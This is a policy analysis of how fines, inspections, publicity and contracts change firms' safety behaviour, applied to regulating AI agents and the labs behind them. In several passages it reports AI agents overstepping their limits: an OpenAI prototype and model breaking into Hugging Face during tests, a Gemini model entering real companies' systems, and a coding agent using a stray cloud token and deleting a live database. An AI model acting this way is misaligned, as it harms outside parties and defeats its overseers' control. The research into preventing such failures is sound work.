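If 1,000 firms each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year, regardless of what regulators do, about 100 of them will have one in the first year. Suppose a regulator fines all 100. Only about ten of them will have another accident in the second year, so accidents among the fined firms will fall by 90% even though the fines had no effect. Comparing them with the 900 firms that were not fined would show that the fines did not cause the fall, because about 10% of those firms will also have an accident in the second year.

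Real firms differ in how risky they are, so the illusion is usually smaller than this. But it can affect any case that starts with an unusually bad year, as most famous cases do.

Famous cases can also make penalties look weaker than they are, because enforcement records don't include the safeguards that firms add after seeing a rival fined. Twitter, for instance, may have changed its use of phone numbers because of the case against Facebook.

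A comparison group solves this problem. A lottery gives the best one, because the firms a regulator draws differ only by chance from the rest. Without a lottery, researchers can compare firms just above a threshold with firms just below it, or firms that a law covers with similar firms it doesn't cover.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, workplace inspectors in California inspected some randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. The inspected firms later had 9.5% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or survival.

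The inspections were random, but the comparison was not fully randomized. The researchers did not have the list the inspectors had drawn from, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms they had drawn, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, named after the study it assesses, rates the evidence as moderate. The reviewers found it reassuring that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

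The same three researchers later studied a larger lottery run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. It covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, gives the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The workplaces OSHA drew had 3% fewer injuries involving time off work over the year of the draw and the next three years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, which implies a 4% reduction for each inspected workplace.

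If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The estimate is probably too low, because over the following three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not drawn.

The team's published estimate is higher than the 0.8 injuries in the earlier summary. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period explains part of the gap, and a different treatment of later inspections in the comparison group may explain more. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost the agency roughly $1,400 on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one, not counting what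 the firms spent.

The researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked almost as well.

These studies cannot separate the effect of a fine from the other effects of an inspection, because an inspector may point out a hazard, frighten the managers and impose a fine in the same visit. A study of pollution enforcement by Shimshack and Ward (2005) comes closer to isolating the effect of fines. When inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led to a fine, violations fell substantially across the state, but inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other firms. Shimshack and Ward concluded that fines influence other firms through the regulator's reputation.

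### What a press release did to the neighbours

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. Local newspapers often ran the story. When OSHA announced $73,275 in penalties against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, for example, the local paper reported them the same day and described the missing guardrails and improper wiring.

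The cutoff created a natural experiment, because a workplace with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Matthew Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened near workplaces on either side of the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%. They also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, so the improvement was not limited to record-keeping.

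For comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. News about a neighbour therefore seems to have had more effect than a visit from an inspector. The number of inspections that one press release can replace is much less certain. Johnson's 2017 draft put it at 40 or more, while the published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), puts it at 210.

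Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, whether Johnson measured strength by the share of a county's workers who belonged to a union or by whether state law limited unions' power to collect fees. The most likely reason is that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acted in advance to avoid a dispute. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson suggested that social media might partly replace local papers that have closed.

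These results show the effect of publicity but little about the effect of a fine's size, since penalties just above and just below the cutoff were almost equal. OSHA also had not announced the policy, and firms may react less once such stories are routine. Given the finding about unions, a public account of an AI agent's failure may change little at other companies unless employees, customers or others can punish those companies for ignoring it.

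### What carmakers learn from recalls

A recall tells engineers what failed, so it could teach a company more than a fine does. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, tested this on 27 car makes that accounted for about 95% of American passenger car sales between 1995 and 2011. They compared the size of a make's recalls, relative to its sales in the previous year, with the number of problems buyers reported with its new cars a year later and with injuries from vehicle faults the year after that.

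Larger recalls preceded more reliable cars, fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. The reliability scores covered all of a make's new models, including models it had not recalled, so the engineers had apparently learned more than how to fix one part. The improvement was greater at companies whose models shared more platforms and factories, because sharing makes it easier to apply a lesson from one model to another. It was smaller for brands that already had a good reputation.

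The effects look small, though. If the study's coefficients are in the same units as its averages, recalling one additional year's worth of sales goes with about 0.9 fewer injuries per million cars sold, against an average of about 70, and 0.065 fewer recalls a year, against an average of 7.3. Both are reductions of around 1%. The study is also observational, and a make that has just had its worst year will probably do better the next year whether or not it learns anything. The researchers controlled for each make's earlier results, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

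*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examines whether carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls or from recalls forced by the regulator. Managers who choose a recall may be more committed to finding the cause, but a forced recall may push them to change old habits. Across all recalls of passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999, voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning after forced recalls, though the pattern differed between specialist carmakers and those with a wide range of models.

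This is some evidence against relying on compulsion, but forced recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. A carmaker can have fewer of them because its cars are safer, or because it has learned to announce a recall before the regulator insists. Carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may also have been better run from the start. Many recalls are also hard to classify, such as Tesla's Autopilot recall, which was only formally voluntary.

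Carmakers also seem to watch each other when they decide when to announce a recall. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) found that American car recalls tend to come in clusters, and that the first company's share price fell more than those of the companies that followed. A company that already knows about a defect can therefore gain by waiting for a competitor to announce a recall. Several carmakers may also buy the same faulty part, which would produce clusters even if none of them waited. If AI labs behave the same way, the timing of a group of disclosures in one month could depend as much on when the first lab made its announcement as on when the incidents happened.

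### Websites before and after the GDPR

The GDPR is useful to researchers because it exposed a very large number of firms to possible penalties on a known date, 25 May 2018. Researchers can see part of the firms' response from outside. Most websites use technology vendors, other companies that supply advertisements, visitor statistics or buttons for sharing a page. A visitor's browser has to contact each vendor, so software can count them.

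Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, with software that appeared to be a user in France. (Garrett Johnson is not the Johnson who studied OSHA.) One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and three quarters of that drop had come within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the total had returned to its earlier level. Only the use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, was still down, by 6% after an initial fall of 24%.

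Websites may have feared fines at first, then returned to their old practices when they saw none. European regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so without the law the total might have risen well above its old level. The researchers had no clean comparison group to settle this.

Sites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than sites with a large share, which suggests that the size of the possible penalty mattered. A fine under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, however little of that revenue comes from Europe. For a company that earns $1 billion a year and only 5% of it in the EU, the maximum is $40 million, or 80% of its EU revenue. For a company that earns everything in the EU, the maximum is 4% of its EU revenue. *Privacy & market concentration*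 (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), an earlier draft of the study, reported as a main finding that sites facing greater penalties dropped more vendors. The 2022 version presents the link to the design of the fine as a conjecture.

As a side effect, websites also tended to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% in the first week, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. A company worried about penalties for deploying AI agents might similarly prefer a well-known lab to a small supplier, even if the small supplier's model were just as safe.

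Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared publishers subject to the GDPR with publishers that were not, following 294 in total from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers increased in both groups, but publishers under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer each than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.79%. This suggests that the law had a lasting effect, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

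The two teams disagree about advertising. Garrett Johnson's team found that the reduction lasted longest in advertising, whereas Miller's team found little effect on advertising trackers and a larger effect on trackers that collect and share personal data. The teams used different samples and categories, and advertising may have recovered further in 2019, after the earlier study ended.

A comparison group can mislead here because many companies outside Europe changed their websites for everyone. In a paper on the economics of the GDPR, the CNIL (2025) warns that most studies depend on a group the law did not affect, and that these changes make such a group hard to find. If the comparison websites also removed trackers, Miller's team will have underestimated the law's effect. The CNIL adds that researchers often cannot separate the law's effects from those of decisions that large technology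 companies made at the same time. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a survey of this research, Garrett Johnson (2022) identifies uneven enforcement as another difficulty.

### After the fine

All this research is about a law and the threat of penalties for breaking it. Little research examines what a company does after it has been fined under the GDPR. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research on European data protection law from 1995 to March 2022. Many studies covered fines, but they mostly compared the size of fines between countries or tried to predict them.

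Li and colleagues found little or no work that tested whether the GDPR achieved its aims. Researchers had studied topics where data were easy to collect, such as privacy policies, consent banners and people's right to see their data. They had rarely examined security or risk assessments, and had never examined some parts of the law. One experiment in the review shows why an easy measure can mislead. When a telecoms company tried new consent requests on customers from 33,629 households, the share who let it use data about their household's services rose from 4.3% to 27.6%. The company was following the law more closely and could also use more data.

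A study of fines also has to decide whether to date a penalty from its announcement or its payment. By spring 2025 Ireland's regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* Most of these companies have not yet paid anything, and some may win on appeal, as OpenAI did in Rome.

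Investors seem to react to announcements of fines. Ford and colleagues (2021) studied 25 announcements of GDPR fines and found that the companies' shares lost about 1% over three days, relative to what the market would predict. For a company worth €50 billion, that is €500 million, far more than most fines. The sample is small, and researchers dispute whether such losses last. The average also does not hold for every company, since Facebook's shares rose on news of its penalty.

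The regulator's resources may matter as much as the fines. German states have separate data protection authorities that enforce the same law with very different budgets. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, used these differences to study how firms responded to the GDPR's requirement for clear privacy policies. On average, the policies became harder to read despite this requirement. Firms complied better where the authority had more money and in industries that regulators had watched closely in the past. However, richer states may differ in other ways that affect compliance, and a readable policy does not show that a firm handles data properly.

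The cookie banner study by Dimova and colleagues is also a reason not to give fines too much credit. Reject buttons spread slightly faster in 2024 than in 2022, the year after France fined Google and Facebook, and no single penalty explains the 2024 rise. The researchers suggest that new European guidelines from October 2023 may have contributed.

The best sign that data protection law reduced actual harm comes from a study of data breaches. The trade magazine Power Systems Design reports that firms exposed to the GDPR became less likely to suffer a breach, which amounted to ten fewer breaches a year. Their sales also grew 5.8 to 6.6 percentage points more slowly than those of comparable firms. Breach counts include only the breaches that somebody discovers and reports. The GDPR made reporting compulsory, which should have raised the count, so the actual decrease was probably larger than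 the measured one, unless some firms responded by not reporting breaches.

### Privacy officers and engineers

Counting things from outside cannot show why a company changed, so some researchers have asked the people who work there. Their answers conflict.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers said uncertainty about what the FTC would punish had strengthened their position. Because no checklist could guarantee that a company would avoid punishment, their companies needed somebody senior to judge what customers and regulators would accept. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also helped, because they turned security failures into news.

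Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, other product staff, lawyers and privacy professionals for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). The engineers rarely met with privacy office staff and tended to reduce privacy to security or to giving users a notice. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argued that compliance work had displaced design. Employees filled in assessments and believed they were protecting privacy, while the products kept collecting data.

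Differences between the samples explain much of the disagreement. Leading privacy officers work at companies that take the job seriously, and they have reason to overstate their influence. An engineer whose designs the privacy office has never changed cannot see what it achieved elsewhere, for example by stopping a project before it started. The researchers also asked about different things. A privacy officer can gain staff, budget and access to the chief executive without changing any products, so both accounts could be true of the same company, as the history of Meta's privacy programme suggests.

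*A Mixed-method Study on Security and Privacy Practices in Danish Companies* (Dalela, Giallorenzo and colleagues, 2021), based on 107 survey responses and 11 interviews, found that managers and developers had different ideas of who was responsible for security and what the problems were. Among those who answered about software development, 45% at large companies said that security was addressed after the fact or not at all, compared with 18% at smaller ones. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, and people who volunteer for a survey on security may care about it more than most.

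Ordinary employees are more positive about the GDPR. *GDPR* (Buckley, Caulfield and Becker, 2024) surveyed 273 and then 102 people in Britain who had stayed with the same employer before, during and after the law's introduction. Respondents reported concrete changes in how their workplaces handled data and thought the law was good for their company. This suggests that the GDPR produced more than paperwork, though the evidence relies on people's memories of changes they may have helped to make.

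David Thaw's *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014) draws on interviews with chief information security officers and records of breaches. Some American laws require firms to draw up their own security plans, while others impose a specific duty, such as notifying customers of a breach. Thaw concluded that the two kinds of law worked better together than either did alone. The notification laws generally exempted encrypted data, and officers said this had led them to encrypt laptops, sometimes neglecting other security work to do so. A narrow rule can evidently get a company to build a safeguard, but the company may then neglect something the rule doesn't mention. An order that specified only how fast an AI agent must stop could lead a company to neglect monitoring in the same way.

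### Whether firms report their own violations

An AI lab often has the only full record of what its agents did, so it matters a great deal whether the lab reports incidents. Regulators can encourage reporting by offering lower penalties to firms that come forward or by threatening those that don't. The best evidence on which approach works better comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

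In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and punishment therefore seem to work together, because a firm that doubts it would have been caught has a low expected penalty and gains little from a discount.

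*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these facilities less often, and the improvement suggests that this trust was justified. But firms choose whether to disclose, and those that do may already have been improving. Many disclosures under the policy also concerned missing reports, which are easier to admit and cheaper to correct than pollution. A lab might likewise report minor incidents readily but hesitate to report a serious one, so a regulator that counts reports would also need to look at what is in them.

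### Violations fall further than injuries

Most of these results suggest that firms respond when they expect to be checked, and that they respond to what happens to other firms as well as to themselves. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

| What researchers counted | Examples | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Injuries after a random inspection, in Levine and colleagues and the two OSHA estimates | 3% to 10% lower |
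| Violations of safety rules | Later inspections of the same workplace | 28% to 48% lower |
| Violations at other firms | Neighbours of a workplace named in a press release | 73% lower where OSHA publicised the penalties |
| What a product does | Trackers, in Miller and colleagues | 15% lower than in the comparison group |
| Documents | Privacy policies, in Gambato and colleagues | Less readable on average |

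The difference between the first two rows matters most for judging penalties. An inspection seems to reduce violations at a workplace several times as much as it reduces injuries. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different samples, but there is good reason to expect a gap, since inspectors look for breaches of written rules and firms fix what inspectors look for. Many injuries have causes that no rule covers. An authority that penalised deployers for missing logs or approval steps could therefore record far fewer violations while agents caused nearly as much damage as before.

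Some findings conflict. Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers learn less from recalls forced by a regulator than from voluntary ones, whereas Shimshack and Ward found that an inspection affected other firms only when it led to a fine. Both findings can be true if penalties are better at getting firms' attention than at teaching them what to fix. Privacy researchers still disagree about whether compliance staff change products. More interviews are unlikely to settle that question, which would require testing the products of companies with strong and weak privacy offices.

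An authority could produce much better evidence about AI agents by copying OSHA's inspection lottery. If it had the staff to inspect 200 of 2,000 deployers a year, it could choose the 200 at random, test their agents and then compare their incident rate with that of the other 1,800. It would need incident reports from all 2,000 and an independent check on those reports, since a firm that monitors its agents well will report more incidents.

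## How penalties reach the company that built the model

An authority can penalise a frontier lab directly, or it can penalise a deployer and rely on the deployer to put pressure on the lab. The direct route became much stronger in August 2026, when the European Union gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of AI models, though it has not yet fined one. The indirect route looks weak, partly because contracts tend to leave most of the cost with the deployer, which usually cannot change the model. In a recent economic model, raising fines on deployers beyond some point also stops affecting how much the lab spends on safety.

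### The EU's powers over model developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine developers just for refusing a request for information. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

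If OpenAI earned $2 billion a month for a year, roughly what ChatGPT was bringing in during the spring of 2026, the maximum fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be $720 million. That is 3,600 times the most California could get by counting 80 incidents at $2,500 each. The previous section on OpenAI used an invented figure of $200 million a year for its new monitoring. Monitoring at that price would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $720 million fine by 28 percentage points.

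The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received them and describes two sets of questions, one about the security and risks of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, about one for each company that received a request, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

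The questions about security are closely related to runtime safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed three topics in October: security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how models are used. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

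A lab will answer these questions with more documents, which the AI Office may find hard to check. The Office's power to evaluate models does not help much here, because evaluators with access only to a model cannot tell whether the lab's test environments and internal monitors work.

OpenAI announced its compulsory monitoring on 26 August, two days after the first letters went out, which is too soon for the letters to have caused it. Since 2024, OpenAI had known when the EU's powers would begin, so the prospect of enforcement could have had some influence, but the attack on Hugging Face that July is the simpler explanation.

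### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that other legal experts also have doubts. It also reports that a third lab, Google, disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

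The exemption probably helps OpenAI most with the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company never meant to release it. It should help less with Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which also took part. If a court accepted the lawyers' argument in full, a lab could face a fine for an agent it sells but not for a more capable one that escapes from a test.

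The EU may soon open its first AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as still questioning the two labs. On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January.

AIhub is more pessimistic about European enforcement because the EU has delayed much of it until 2027 and 2028 and has withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. However, the regulator's new powers over labs that build general-purpose models began on schedule.

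### The FTC chair and the Rytr order

US FTC chair Andrew Ferguson argued in September 2026 that existing consumer protection and product liability law covers agents and that new laws can wait. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he thinks companies do to avoid liability. Ferguson said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what somebody told it to do.

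Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. These logs would be a useful safeguard while the agent is running if somebody read them in time. But no rule requires them yet, and the FTC could use them as evidence against the company.

The comparison with a tool is clear when a lab runs its own agent, because the lab is both the maker and the user. When a shop runs an agent on a lab's model, the comparison seems to make the shop responsible, and Ferguson has been reluctant to penalise toolmakers. In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that the law requires proof of substantial injury and that the FTC was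 stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chair and the FTC had set the order aside.

A lab that only supplies a model could use the same argument. It would be less convincing for OpenAI's tests, where OpenAI ran the agents itself and Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in. Even so, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking law is poorly suited to agents.

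### What reached Rite Aid's vendors

A year before the Rytr order, the FTC punished the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI that it bought from two outside vendors. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC's complaint of December 2023 alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong.

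Rite Aid paid no fine but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. It also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell third parties that had received the data to do the same.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid had very little effect on the two vendors. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against either of them, and there was no fine for them to share. The ban did not reduce their sales, since Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The only part of the order that clearly affected them was the instruction to delete data, which did not require them to make their software more accurate.

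The order could have affected vendors by changing what retailers asked for when buying the technology. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for not checking how accurate the technology was, and alleged that one vendor's contract expressly refused to guarantee accuracy. Any retailer that read the complaint had a reason to ask its own vendor for test results. Nobody seems to have studied whether retailers did so. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so it never returned to the market as a more demanding customer.

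### The White House accord

Several labs also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

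Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the commitments even though they are voluntary. The likely legal basis is deception, since a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one may be misleading its customers. Enforcement would be slow, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and mild, because a first violation rarely costs a company any money.

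The accord could still matter if the auditors test the safeguards, unlike the assessors under the FTC's older orders, who relied on what managers told them. The FTC's investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, one of the organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack. Worry about their own position could make auditors more careful, or make good ones harder to hire.

### British rules for deployers

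British regulators have been clear that a business deploying an AI agent cannot escape responsibility by blaming its supplier or the agent's autonomy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, "even if someone else designed or provides the AI agent". On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) through their joint forum, the DRCF. It sets out how existing law applies to personal agents.

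The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, says that greater autonomy and errors that spread between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". In practice, a regulator that cannot trace an error is likely to pursue the deployer, whose name is on the website, rather than the company that built the model.

In one of the CMA's examples, a shop uses an agent to process refunds. If the agent ignores the shop's returns policy, the CMA expects the shop to refine its prompts and workflows quickly. It also expects an experienced person to review the agent's exchanges with customers. The shop can do both without the lab. For the model itself, the CMA suggests that a business discuss compliance with its supplier, and the law firm Cripps advises deployers to test agents before buying them and to get protection in the contract. A contract clause mostly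 determines who pays, but testing could lead a lab to improve its model if enough buyers reject it.

The CMA can put pressure on a lab directly when the lab sells its own agent. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of discussions with the regulator. CMA (2026) reports that Meta made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers, and it reports no change to the agent itself. Fairer terms may help a customer whose agent wastes money, but they don't make the agent less likely to waste it. The CMA said it would closely review how Muse works in practice.

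### Who could have prevented a deleted database

Many cases involve more than two companies. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent had a problem with its login credentials, it tried to fix it with a cloud access token from a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume that held PocketOS's live database.

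| Company | Role | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Built the model | How the model behaves when it lacks permission for a step |
| Cursor | Built the agent around the model | Whether the agent must ask a person before deleting anything |
| PocketOS | Used the agent | Where it keeps tokens and backups |
| Cloud provider | Stored the data | Whether a token alone is enough to delete a volume |

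PocketOS was the victim here, but if its customers had lost their bookings and complained, an authority would probably have investigated PocketOS first. A penalty might then have led it to store its tokens securely and keep backups elsewhere. Both safeguards work with any lab's model, so a penalty on a deployer can reduce harm even if none of it reaches the lab.

The drawback is that every other customer would have to learn the same lesson. Anthropic would protect them all at once if it trained the model not to use credentials it happens to find. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees fundamental gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. A think tank, interface, proposes to close such gaps by moving responsibility to developers as users have less control over their agents. It points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which similarly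 shifts responsibility away from the person in a self-driving car.

The analogy is only partly convincing because a deployer, unlike a passenger in a car, has some control over what the system can do, since it chooses which accounts and files its agent can reach. If the lab paid all the penalties, deployers would have less reason to limit that access. It would make more sense to divide responsibility according to which company could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost, but an authority would need good logs from every company involved to work that out.

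### Passing a fine on by contract

A deployer can try to recover a fine from its supplier, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. Software suppliers commonly limit such promises, often to about what the customer paid them over the previous year. Small customers generally have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

In an invented example, ten shops run refund agents on the same lab's model, and each pays the lab $200,000 a year. Faults in the model lead to fines of $5 million a year for each shop, or $50 million in total. The lab could prevent 80% of the fines by spending $10 million a year on retraining the model.

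| Contract | The lab's share of the fines | Pass-through | What retraining saves the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays nothing | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Lab pays up to one year's fees | $2m | 4% | $1.6m |
| Lab pays a quarter | $12.5m | 25% | $10m |
| Lab pays everything | $50m | 100% | $40m |

Retraining would cost the lab $10 million and prevent $40 million in fines, so the lab has a financial reason to retrain only if it bears at least 25% of the fines. With the usual kind of cap, it bears 4%. The shops could threaten to leave, but losing all of them would cost the lab only another $2 million a year.

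The shops could also offer to pay for the retraining. If each paid the lab an extra $1 million a year, they would cover the cost, and each would still be $3 million better off on average. But a shop benefits from a safer model whether or not it contributes, so each would prefer the others to pay. A single large customer, such as a bank that spends tens of millions of dollars on the model, could solve this by making the retraining a condition of its contract.

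Suppliers accept liability when enough customers want it. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products' output if they left the built-in filters on. Google and OpenAI made similar promises that year. A condition like Microsoft's would work well for agents because it would give customers a reason to keep a runtime safeguard on. But a lab may be less willing to cover an agent's actions, since the possible damage depends on permissions that the customer chooses.

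### When higher fines stop reaching the lab

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* analyses the same problem with game theory. One lab supplies a model to two or more competing firms. The lab first chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the lab over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally decides how much to produce. Everyone maximises profit:

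Lab's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − lab's safety spending

Firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − firm's safety spending

Only the firms that deploy the agents bear the losses from accidents, through fines and damaged reputations. Accidents add *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* to a firm's cost per unit of output, and larger fines increase *b*. Here *n* is the lab's training and *k* is the firm's own. *β* determines how quickly training reduces accidents, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's general training carries over to the firm's particular task.

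The lab has a reason to invest in safety even though it pays for no accidents, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the lab can charge for part of that value. In the paper's model, higher fines always increase the total amount of safety training, but not always the lab's share of it. The table applies the paper's formulas to 20 firms, with invented values: *β* = 1, *ρ* = 0.5, the same training cost for everyone, subscription fees, a lab that gets half of the gain from each deal, and no accident costs other than fines.

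| Size of fine | Lab's training | Each firm's own training | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 64 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

The safety level equals the deploying firm's own training plus the square root of the lab's. When the fine rises from 1 to 4, the lab more than doubles its training. Above 4, the lab adds no more training, however large the fine becomes, and the deploying firms do all the additional training.

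Firms that face large fines train the model to the safety level they want, however much training the lab has already done. A little more training by the lab therefore doesn't make their products safer. It only saves them some of their own training, so the lab can charge only for that saving, which doesn't depend on the size of the fine. The lab still loses money as fines rise, because its customers earn less and will pay lower fees. Part of the penalty therefore reaches the lab as a cost, but it doesn't give the lab a reason to make the model safer.

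A minimum safety standard for deployers can lead the lab to train more, up to the same ceiling as before. If the fine is 1 and a regulator requires every firm to reach a safety level of 5, the lab would raise its training from 10 units to 25, because its customers would pay it to save them the work. A standard for the lab itself can save money without making products safer. If the fine is 16 and an auditor makes the lab do 64 units of training instead of 25, the firms each cut their own from 5 to 2 and the safety level stays at 10. The 20 firms save 60 units in total, while the lab adds only 39. The auditor would have to require more than 100 units before any product became safer. The paper warns that very strict standards could drive the lab out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model.

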